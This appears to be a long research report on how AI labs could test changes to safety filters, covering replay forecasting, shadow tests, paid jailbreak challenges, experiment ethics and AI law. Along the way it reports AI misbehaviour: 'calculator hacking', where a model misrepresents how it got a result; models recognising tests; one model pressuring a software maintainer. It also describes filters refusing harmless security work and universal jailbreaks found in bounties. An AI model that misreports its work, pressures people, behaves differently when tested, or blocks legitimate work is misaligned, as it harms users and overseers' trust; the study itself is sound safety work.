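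| Natural experiment: analysts study a change that happened for other reasons | None beyond the change itself | How did people respond to that change? |
| Shadow test: a new safeguard judges live traffic but does not act on it | Almost none, since users see no difference | How often would it block real requests? |
| Paid attack programme: a lab rewards outsiders for breaking a safeguard | Testers may obtain harmful answers or leak a technique | How hard is it to break? |
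| Added protection: some users get an extra safeguard and the rest keep the baseline | More false refusals for some users | What does the extra safeguard change in real use? |

### Replaying past conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a replay method for forecasting how often an unreleased model will misbehave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues set out five steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

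1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with an older model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply. Everything before it stays as it was.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Other models grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, and the share that fail becomes the forecast.
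5. After release, the same graders measure real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts and coding agents, so the results may not apply to them.

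For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which prevented it from adjusting them later to fit the results. It filed the first set on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, then improved the simulation and filed revised forecasts on April 20. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's usual test uses prompts that caused trouble for earlier models, and OpenAI warns that error rates on them don't represent average use. Across three launches, the real rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases where both methods had made a prediction. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of them (92%), and the usual test in seven (54%).

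Thirteen cases are not many, and three of the usual test's six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a rise or a fall. Without those three cases, the simulation would still be ahead, with nine correct out of ten against the usual test's seven. But much of its original lead came from detecting changes in a category where the old prompts had become too easy.

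Forecasting the size of a rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15. Some errors were much larger, as with "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

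A simple alternative to simulation is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer in eight. A lab most needs to know about these changes, and it can never predict them by assuming no change.

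Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Williams and colleagues estimated that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Copying the environment is hardest for agents that edit files or send requests to other systems. An unreleased model can't safely repeat those actions on live systems, so OpenAI had another model imitate the systems' responses. At first, a model asked which of two runs was real chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After the team gave the imitating model the original record, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

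Replay also reduces a problem in the AISI simulations, where newer models often wrote that they were in a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real use or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 99% of conventional tests as tests. This suggests that a replay contains few clues that would prompt a model to behave unusually well.

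OpenAI has continued to use the method. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found about half as many serious warning flags as with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings.

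People outside the company can do this with public data, though less accurately. When the team replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error factor was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

OpenAI used replay to compare models, but a lab could also use it to test a change to a safeguard while keeping the model the same. To study a narrower safety margin, the lab could take security requests that the wide margin had blocked, let the model answer them in a sealed system, and ask experts how useful the answers would be to an attacker. The experts would see what the narrower margin would have released, which they couldn't learn from rescoring the logs, and the people who made the requests would still receive nothing.

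### What a replay leaves out

A replay normally ends after one reply. If the old model refused a request and the new one answers it, we can't tell from the log what the user would have asked next. The old policy also influenced how users opened the conversation. An attacker who had learned to get around the old filter wrote the message for that filter, and would probably write a different one for its replacement.

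Researchers have tried to fill this gap with simulated users. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built them from 89 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. Its system infers what each programmer wanted and what made them object, then uses this to respond to a new agent. To check whether the simulated users adapted sensibly, the researchers replayed each session with two agents, one that repeated actions the real programmer had objected to and one that avoided them. The second agent should have done better, and it did in about 66% of comparisons, where chance would be 50%. Three other kinds of simulated user showed no clear difference between the agents.

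This is progress, but simulated users are still a weak substitute for real ones. In about half of the replays, Kim and colleagues' simulated programmers asked for extra work that the real ones never requested. *CARE* (2026), which describes a simulator for customer-service agents, acknowledges that nobody had yet compared its users' behaviour with that of real customers. Attackers would be even harder to simulate, because they hide their aims and can switch accounts, and the logs contain few examples of how they react to a filter that is new to them.

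Replay also misses rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure anything that happens in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, so it would miss catastrophic misuse, which is far rarer.

### Changes that have already happened

Records of past changes can show how real people responded. In a natural experiment, an event that nobody arranged for research affects some people but not others, or affects people at different times. Analysing it adds no risk because the event has already happened.

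The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 might provide evidence without weakening anyone's protection. For 19 days nobody could use the model, so anyone who wanted it for an attack had to wait or go elsewhere. Anthropic did not estimate the effect on misuse when it announced the model's return, but its records could support a comparison.

Suppose, as an invented example, that people who tried Fable 5 in its first three days made 400 suspicious requests a day to Anthropic's other models before the suspension and 520 during it. Suspicious requests from everyone else rose 10%, from 1,000 to 1,100 a day. If the first group's requests would also have risen 10% without the suspension, to 440, the suspension led to about 80 extra suspicious requests a day. The German lake study compared trends in the same way, and economists call this method "difference in differences". It fails if the two groups'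 requests would have changed at different rates without the suspension, which is a real concern here because people who try a new model in its first three days are not typical.

The suspension removed the model and its filter together, so even a good estimate of its effects could not show what the filter had been preventing, only where people go when they lose access.

Staggered launches give a closer comparison because some people have the new version while others wait. After the government gave its approval on June 26, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations while still negotiating access for other partners. It also planned to restore Fable 5 on its own services before the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. Neither order was random, and American organisations may differ from foreign ones in ways that affect misuse. But the government's decision about nationality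 probably had little to do with how each organisation had behaved, so the comparison is fairer than one between vetted and unvetted customers.

A lab could use an outage to measure the effect of a single filter. If a fault turns off a security classifier for two hours on a Tuesday, the lab can compare the model's answers in those hours with its answers at the same time on other Tuesdays. Attackers who don't know about the fault have no reason to change their behaviour, so the comparison would capture the filter's immediate effect but not how attackers would respond if it were permanently removed. The 133 million contractor chats that Anthropic ran without its bioweapon filters are a much longer record of this kind.

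Comparing the weeks before and after a change is less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between that model and the next. Part of this variation came from adjustments OpenAI made during deployment. If misuse fell by a third after a lab tightened a filter, the lab would need to know how often misuse falls that much with an unchanged filter before crediting the new one.

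### Shadow tests

A shadow test lets a lab try a new filter on live traffic. The new filter records whether it would have blocked each request, but only the existing safeguards act on requests. Anthropic used a shadow test to develop its Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on artificial examples based on a written list of allowed and forbidden content.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test of the first published version on 10,000 machine-written attack prompts. Attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. Running the classifiers took 23.7% more computing. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance.

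Anthropic shadow-tested a later version on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its two stages. First, a detector that needs very little computing checks all traffic by reading the model's internal activity as it writes. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the system combines both judgments. The filter would have refused 1 in 2,000 requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1% to computing.

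Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than the original's, comparing 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%. The drop looks much smaller in Cunningham and colleagues' side-by-side comparison of four systems.

| System | Computing cost (oldest = 100) | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate filters for questions and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
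| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage filter | 28 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage filter with the cheap detector | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

On these figures, refusals were about a third lower in the newest system than in the oldest, and slightly lower still in the two systems between them. The reduction in computing is much clearer than the reduction in refusals.

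The refusal rate in a shadow test includes every request the filter would have blocked, even those it should block. Someone has to review the flagged requests to find the false refusals. The test also can't show how users would have reacted to a refusal, because they never saw one.

A lab can also run a looser filter in shadow while the strict one stays in force. But the strict filter blocks some requests before the model answers them, so a looser filter that checks answers would have nothing to check for those requests. The lab would need to generate the missing answers privately, which combines a shadow test with a replay.

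### Paying people to attack

Ordinary traffic contains few skilled attacks, so a shadow test is a poor measure of how well a filter would stop them. Labs therefore pay people to attack their filters. In Anthropic's first programme for the classifiers, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. The company offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" attack, a single method that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. But the filter they attacked was a prototype that also refused too many harmless requests, so the result didn't show that a more practical filter would stop such attacks.

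In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight levels, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, so if the challenge had ended then, Anthropic would have reported no failures. In the last two days four participants passed them all, one with a universal attack, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, but a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. In other respects, real attackers may have the advantage. Participants in one paid programme found no universal attack on the two-stage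 filter, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The rates in the table are also less certain than they look. Testers found five serious weaknesses in the two-stage filter in 569,000 attempts, and one in the newest system in 198,000. If the newest system were as weak as the two-stage filter, testers would still find one weakness or none nearly half the time. Anthropic also revised the questions and payments from one programme to the next, which makes the rates harder to compare. The evidence that the newest system uses less computation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break than the two-stage filter.

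A successful attack may also do little harm. When one test put two kinds of attack prompt around ordinary science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Anthropic's draft scale for rating attacks on its security filter begins with how far an attack takes somebody beyond the tools they already have. An attack that takes them no further gets the lowest rating, whatever its other features. A scale like this helps connect a broken filter with actual harm, but no attack programme can measure how many people outside it are attempting attacks.

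### Adding protection for some users

To measure how ordinary users and attackers respond, a lab has to change something they can notice. It can do this without lowering anyone's protection below the baseline by giving a random group an extra safeguard and leaving everyone else's safeguards unchanged.

Suppose a lab adds a second security classifier for 1,000 of its 2,000 business customers, chosen by lottery. It can count how many more requests the classifier blocks, how often people rephrase them, and how many customers leave, which it could not learn from a replay or a shadow test. Mistaken blocks do less harm if the lab sends blocked requests to a less capable model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, because users still get an answer.

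Extra protection can have bad effects, as Google's accidental penalty did. Attackers may also move to the customers without the second classifier, and a simple comparison of the two groups would overstate the classifier's benefit.

Delay can also be harmful when a lab is closing a known gap. Anthropic trained its stricter Fable 5 classifier to block a technique the government already knew about. Keeping half its customers on the old classifier to compare the two would have left that gap open.

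The most important limit is that adding a safeguard shows only what the new safeguard prevents, not what the existing ones do. If a second classifier lowers misuse from 10 cases per 100,000 conversations to 9, the lab learns that the second classifier prevents one case, but the first might be preventing 90 or none.

### What only a live change can settle

The extra harm from a looser filter can be broken into three parts:

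extra harm = N × a × h

Here N is the number of extra answers the filter lets through, a is the share that go to people who intend harm, and h is the average harm each of those answers adds beyond what the person could have done anyway. Suppose a shadow test shows that a narrower margin would release 100,000 more answers a month, and reviewers judge that 1 in 10,000 would go to an attacker. Attackers would then get ten more answers a month. Experts can estimate h by examining the answers and checking whether other models give the same help.

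All of these estimates describe people who are used to the wide margin. Some attackers have never tried the model because they expect a refusal, so they don't appear in any log. If word spread that the filter was looser, ten answers a month might become 50 or 500. Honest users who had left might also return, and their requests would add to the benefit of loosening the filter. Only a live change can show how many people from each group would come, and how quickly.

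The lab may not need to know how many of these answers to expect under the narrow margin. If it would reject that margin even at ten a month, or accept it even at 500, a live trial could not change its decision. A trial becomes useful if the lab would accept 20 a month but not 200, because it cannot learn which to expect from records made under the wide margin.

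## What do research ethics and law require?

Even when only a live trial can answer a lab's question, the lab has to decide whether the trial would be fair to the people it could harm. Medical researchers usually judge this by equipoise, the standard that a trial is fair only while experts are uncertain which arm is better. A doctor who knows that one treatment is worse shouldn't let a patient be randomly assigned to it.

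The bioethicist Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group. A doctor who suspects that one treatment is better can still enrol patients if well-informed colleagues disagree.

Experts can also be confident and wrong. In the 1980s doctors commonly gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. Some doctors thought giving anyone a placebo instead would be unethical. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial used placebos anyway, and 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebos.

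### When strangers bear the risk

In a drug trial, the patient who may benefit from the treatment also bears its risks. When a lab loosens a safeguard, the user gets an answer, but a stranger may lose money or data, or suffer worse harm. So a lab could be uncertain whether a looser safeguard is better overall, yet fairly sure that it is worse for strangers.

Experts may also be uncertain how some safeguards affect strangers. A narrower margin on security requests gives attackers more help, but it also lets more engineers find and fix flaws. If informed experts disagree about which effect is larger, it is unclear which arm is better for the owners of vulnerable systems, so the trial meets the standard for those owners too. A trial whose only benefit is convenience for users does not meet the standard for them.

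Experts could also agree that a looser biology filter is the worse arm because of the small chance of catastrophe, even if nearly all of them expected it to do no harm during the trial. The lab shouldn't make this judgement alone, since it has a commercial interest in refusing fewer requests.

Consent doesn't solve the problem, because the victims of misuse are often outsiders who, unlike users, haven't even accepted terms of service. One example is the software maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured during the UK security test. A lab can't ask such people for consent beforehand because nobody knows who they will be.

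Researchers in other fields do run experiments without consent. *Informed consent and community engagement in open field research* traces the practice in political science to at least the 1920s, when an experimenter randomly chose districts of Chicago to receive encouragement to vote. But a leaflet about voting carries almost no risk, so this precedent does little to justify a trial that might help someone break into a hospital's computers.

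A safeguard trial exposes people who don't use the system to risk without their consent, but so does ordinary deployment, since no lab asks the public before setting a filter's strictness at launch. The lack of outsiders' consent alone is therefore not a reason to reject a trial. But users can't consent on outsiders' behalf, so the lab still needs to justify the extra risk that the trial imposes on outsiders.

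### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Technology companies often test changes on users without asking them. The best-known dispute over this practice began in June 2014, when Adam Kramer of Facebook and two researchers from Cornell University published an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some posts out of these users' News Feeds, the main page of posts from friends. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, and another saw fewer with negative words. Each time a user loaded the page, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out. Two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

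The effects were very small. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 they wrote, and slightly more negative words. The other group changed in the opposite direction.

The reaction was much larger. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project did not fall under its human research protection programme because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes.

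In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), noted that the Common Rule, the US policy on research with human subjects, didn't bind Facebook as a private company. Verma was nevertheless concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook and the lead researcher apologised. In *Unexpected expectations*, Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) conclude from the apologies that the backlash had surprised both the company and the researcher.

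An AI lab that relied on its terms of service would be in a similar position. Its trial might also do far more harm than Facebook's did, and to people who had never accepted any terms.

### Do people object to the policy or to the experiment?

Facebook was already using an algorithm, which it continually adjusted, to choose which posts people saw. Some researchers think the public judges a formal experiment more harshly than an untested change made for everyone. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Pearson Education, which randomly assigned schools to versions of its software with or without encouraging messages. Critics condemned the test, although apparently nobody had complained when no student received any encouragement. The students without messages attempted more problems than those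 who received them.

Meyer and colleagues tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each person read a short story about a decision and rated it from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In one story, a hospital director wanted doctors to remember safety precautions that prevent deadly infections. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on every doctor's badge, and others read about posters instead. A third group read that the director randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to find out which worked better. On average, participants rated the badges 3.93, the posters 4.35, and the experiment 2.74.

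Results were similar in most other policy areas and among healthcare professionals. In the hospital and drug stories, about 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone made this complaint, although nobody in those stories had given consent either.

*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers a simpler explanation, that people may object to an experiment because they object to one of the policies it tests. Suppose a host plans to serve guests, at random, a dessert with either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of guests can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to the plan, though none of them dislikes experiments. Meyer and colleagues' figures for seven policy areas show how large this effect could be.

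| Policy area | Object to A | Object to B | A and B added | Object to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
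| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

Objections to the experiment exceeded the combined objections to the two policies in only one area, and only slightly. If few people objected to both policies, dislike of one or the other could explain nearly all the objections to the experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues used these data to estimate how each person rated the policy they liked less. Those ratings averaged 3.44, compared with 3.48 for the experiment. The researchers thought the hospital and drug stories had a different problem, because only the experiment made it clear that a doctor was withholding an available option or didn't know which was best.

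In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) answered the statistical objection by asking 1,955 people to rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five stories, the experiment scored lower on average than the policy each person liked less. About 24% of participants objected to the experiment but to neither policy. However, while 44% ranked the experiment worst, 37% ranked it best.

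Later work has not settled how general experiment aversion is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* describes seven studies by Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis. They found the aversion when they repeated an original study exactly, but not in six versions with different wording and more response options. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the exact repetition had succeeded, and they questioned whether the altered versions could refute the finding.

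People may also act differently when a decision is real. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) asked Germans about ways to encourage poor households to replace old refrigerators, and 39% said an experiment was the most moral choice. But when another group's votes could decide what happened to 200 real households, 72% chose the experiment, as did 67% of a small sample of officials and practitioners. Participants might later be paid for predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want the information.

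Public dislike of experiments is probably real in some settings but weaker than the first results suggested. It also can't explain every objection to a safeguard trial. Meyer and colleagues studied policies that most people would accept for everyone. If the public would reject a looser biology filter for everyone, people who object to a trial of it are being consistent, because they object to the filter itself.

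Objections to a trial are harder to defend when a lab could loosen a filter for all its customers without protest. Testing the looser filter on 5% of them would normally expose outsiders to less extra risk and would leave a comparison group. If only the trial attracts scrutiny, the lab has an incentive to make the change for everyone without testing it.

That doesn't excuse a secret trial. Users who don't know about it can't opt out or recognise that an odd answer might be worth reporting, and outsiders can't object to a risk they don't know about. Meyer and colleagues also warn against evaluating policies in secret. A lab has one good reason to conceal which accounts are in which arm, because attackers would look for the looser one. It could still announce that a trial is under way and publish the results afterwards.

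### The King Salmon test

Courts have had to decide when an authority may let a risky activity begin and rely on adjusting it later. The New Zealand Supreme Court (2014) decided this in a case about new salmon farms in the Marlborough Sounds, a group of sea inlets. A board of inquiry had granted the company King Salmon 35-year permits. A local group, Sustain Our Sounds, argued that too little was known about the water to approve the farms.

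The group had a strong point, because the experts agreed that baseline data were lacking, and nobody had modelled the effects of the maximum amount of fish feed. The board thought it would be an ecological disaster if waste from the farms made the water rich in nutrients, though most of the experts considered this unlikely.

The court first held that an authority can consider adaptive management only if it has enough evidence to be reasonably sure that the approach will reduce the uncertainty and control the remaining risk. The judges quoted an Australian court's statement that adaptive management is not a "suck it and see" approach. The farms met this requirement because cautious modelling had shown that the initial amounts of feed would not compromise water quality.

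The court then weighed four factors to decide whether precaution required a ban until more was known.

- The extent of the risk, including how grave the harm would be. A disaster in the Sounds would be grave, but the experts thought it unlikely.
- The importance of the activity. National policy recognised the benefits of fish farming, and the board expected these farms to help the local and regional economy.
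- The degree of uncertainty. It was high, particularly about the baseline and larger amounts of feed.
- How far adaptive management would reduce the risk and the uncertainty. The court called this the vital part of the test and used four conditions to assess it.

The table applies those four conditions to the farms and to a trial of a looser security filter.

| Condition | Salmon farms | Looser security filter |
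|---|---|---|
| Good baseline information | At least a year of measurements before anyone builds a farm | The lab needs a reliable estimate of misuse under the current filter |
| Effective monitoring | Independent annual reports, which outside experts review | Logs show requests and answers, but not what people did with them |
| Limits that trigger action before the damage is too great | Less feed, or removal of fish in serious cases | The lab can set limits in advance, but only for harm it can detect |
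| Effects that can be remedied before they become irreversible | The board implicitly accepted that this was possible | The lab can restore the filter but can't recall the answers |

The permits also required gradual expansion. One farm could start with up to 3,000 tonnes of feed a year. The company had to spend at least three years at the current maximum and meet the environmental standards before each increase, which could be no more than 1,000 tonnes. The farm could never use more than 6,000 tonnes a year.

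The court ruled that the board was entitled to approve this arrangement. It added that even a small remaining risk of wiping out an endangered species might rule out adaptive management, while a larger risk of less serious harm might allow it. By the same reasoning, a small chance of catastrophic misuse could rule out a trial even if a larger chance of ordinary fraud would not.

The test has weaknesses. The board approved the farms before anyone had set numerical water-quality limits, which were to be based on later monitoring. When Sustain Our Sounds doubted that the safeguards would work in practice, the court said the board had made no legal error in relying on them to be properly implemented. But agencies using adaptive management have often failed to pay for the monitoring they promised.

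Even so, the test is stricter than Australia's approach in Macquarie Harbour, where the minister allowed the expansion without a reliable count of the endangered skate. The test doesn't bind AI labs, but it gives a lab or regulator useful questions to answer before a trial.

### What AI law requires

None of the main AI laws directly addresses safeguard trials, so how they apply to such trials is largely untested. The table gives the most likely reading of each law.

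| Law | Position in December 2026 | Likely effect on a safeguard trial |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, real-world testing rules | In force | Probably don't apply to a filter on a released general-purpose model |
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Permit a trial but restrict any change that leaves a serious risk unaddressed |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 1, 2026 | Permits a trial, with disclosure if it changes the lab's published safety framework |
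| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Similar to California's, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents |

The EU's rules on real-world testing come closest to research ethics. They let a company test a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, before putting it on the market. The company generally needs the authorities to approve its plan and participants to give informed consent, which they can withdraw at any time. It must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* records that an amendment extending this framework began to apply in August 2026.

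These rules probably do not cover a trial of a filter on a chatbot already on sale, because the chatbot is neither awaiting release nor, in most uses, high-risk. Even if they did, they would require consent only from people who take part in the test. If an attacker used the chatbot to break into someone's computer, the victim would not be a participant.

The EU's duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models matter more. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists cybersecurity and loss of human control among the risks they must address. A lab could argue that a trial helps it assess risk, while a regulator could reply that the arm with looser safeguards fails to reduce it. The outcome would probably depend on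 how dangerous that arm was, but no public ruling appears to have settled this.

The Act doesn't require a lab to announce such a trial to the public. Labs that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, an updated safety report if their reasons for considering the risk acceptable no longer hold. Loosening an important filter might meet that condition.

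The AI Office has considerable power if it disagrees with a lab. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Any person or organisation can also submit a complaint about suspected violations under the office's exclusive jurisdiction, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). This lets outsiders object to a trial, but only if they know about it. According to Gao, the EU parliamentarian Brando Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

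California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A developer whose framework promised a particular filter for every user could therefore break the law by removing that filter for one arm of a trial. If a trial materially changed the framework, the developer would have to publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The Act also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a developer shouldn't describe a safeguard as universal while some users go without it.

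The California law doesn't require consent from users or outsiders. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law's definition of a critical safety incident mainly covers catastrophic harm and loss of control, so a moderate rise in hacking during a trial would probably not count. New York's law will give developers 72 hours to report.

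None of these laws requires an ethics board to approve a safeguard trial, and the Common Rule generally doesn't cover a company's privately funded research. A lab could therefore comply with all of these laws and still run a trial that fails the test of equipoise.

### Who can stop a trial?

Equipoise can end partway through a trial, when the results begin to favour one arm. In medicine, an independent monitoring board watches for this. Its members, usually doctors and statisticians with no stake in the treatment, see the results for each arm while the researchers running the trial don't. They can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. In 1989 such a board recommended stopping the two heart drugs early because of the extra deaths.

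Boards must guard against false alarms. If they check the results five times and apply the usual 5% test each time, they have about a 14% chance of finding a difference when the arms are equal. They therefore often demand much stronger evidence at the early checks, such as a result that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 times. Many boards accept weaker evidence for stopping because of harm than because of benefit. This would suit a safeguard trial, where losing some information by stopping the looser arm too soon is better than risking more victims by stopping it too late.

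Most medical boards only advise the trial's sponsor, who makes the final decision. Sponsors rarely ignore their advice, partly because regulators and hospitals would want to know why. An AI lab would face less of this pressure.

The salmon permits gave outsiders more control. A panel of experts reviewed the evidence and advised the local council, and the company couldn't build a farm or increase the feed unless the council approved the relevant report. A lab could copy this by making the looser setting expire every two weeks unless an outside board renewed it. The trial would then end if the board was worried, the lab delivered its data late, or the members couldn't agree.

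## Which safeguards could a lab vary on purpose?

An outside board can end a bad trial, but not starting one is better. Some safeguards suit a trial much better than others, and the cases from fisheries, medicine and law suggest five tests for telling them apart.

### Five tests

1. The answer could change a decision. In Walters and Holling's tables, knowledge has no value unless it leads a manager to choose a different policy. On the North West Shelf, only one of the four explanations could have changed the choice of fishery.
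2. The worst harm is bounded and reversible. This comes from the economics of irreversible decisions, and the New Zealand Supreme Court made a version of it a legal condition for salmon farms.
3. There are many separable units. The German lakes met this condition. The badger trial met it only partly, because culling in one area affected farms outside it.
4. The lab can detect harm faster than it accumulates. Officials in Macquarie Harbour had no reliable count of the skates during the years when oxygen was lowest.
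5. Someone outside the product team can stop the trial. Medical trials have monitoring boards for this purpose.

Software engineers already use a version of the detection test. Brooker (2022) explains that releasing software in steps limits the damage from a fault, but only if faults become visible soon enough for a short wait between steps to catch most of them. The harm a trial does before it ends is roughly

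harm = r × (d + s)

where r is the extra harm per day, d is the number of days before the lab notices, and s is the number of days it needs to switch back. A lab can restore a filter within hours, so d matters most. If a looser filter leads to one extra minor intrusion a week and the lab notices after two weeks, the trial causes about two intrusions. If it gives a weapons group a missing step and nobody finds out for a year, a trial lasting eight weeks will end without any sign of trouble.

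The table applies four of the tests to five safeguards. It leaves out the power to stop a trial, which depends on how the lab is run and not on the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Could change a decision | Harm bounded and reversible | Separable units | Fast detection | Test more protection? | Test less? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictness on ordinary security questions | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes, within limits |
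| Replies to users in distress | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Warnings or bans for rule-breakers | Yes | For minor offences | Partly | Mostly | Yes | For minor offences |
| Filters on help with biological weapons | Unlikely | No | No | No | Only to count false refusals | No |
| Permission limits and monitoring for agents | Yes | Depends on what the agent can reach | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Mostly in sealed systems |

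### Ordinary security questions

A strict security filter can block harmless work. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but security specialists encountered them constantly. SC Media quoted Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who found that the model rejected even harmless tasks, such as reading a blog post, if they were related to security.

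The filter also affects other work. Anthropic's later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, because its security safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks.

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes an engineer who asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for weaknesses in the engineer's own product. The tool found one that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. Applying for an exemption meant waiting several business days, showing identity documents and giving up any exemption from data retention. InternetUA's *ШІ все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) reports that some security teams switch to open models on their own computers after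 a refusal. If many do this, a lab with a strict filter may lose honest customers while attackers use the same open models.

These accounts come from people with reasons to complain, and none of them shows how many attacks the filter prevents. But Anthropic is still adjusting the filter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models explains that Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for flaws, but keeps a wide safety margin because the model is more capable. Anthropic applied these choices to everyone at once. A trial could inform the next adjustment, and the lab could limit the harm by loosening the filter only for low-risk requests.

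### Replies to users in distress

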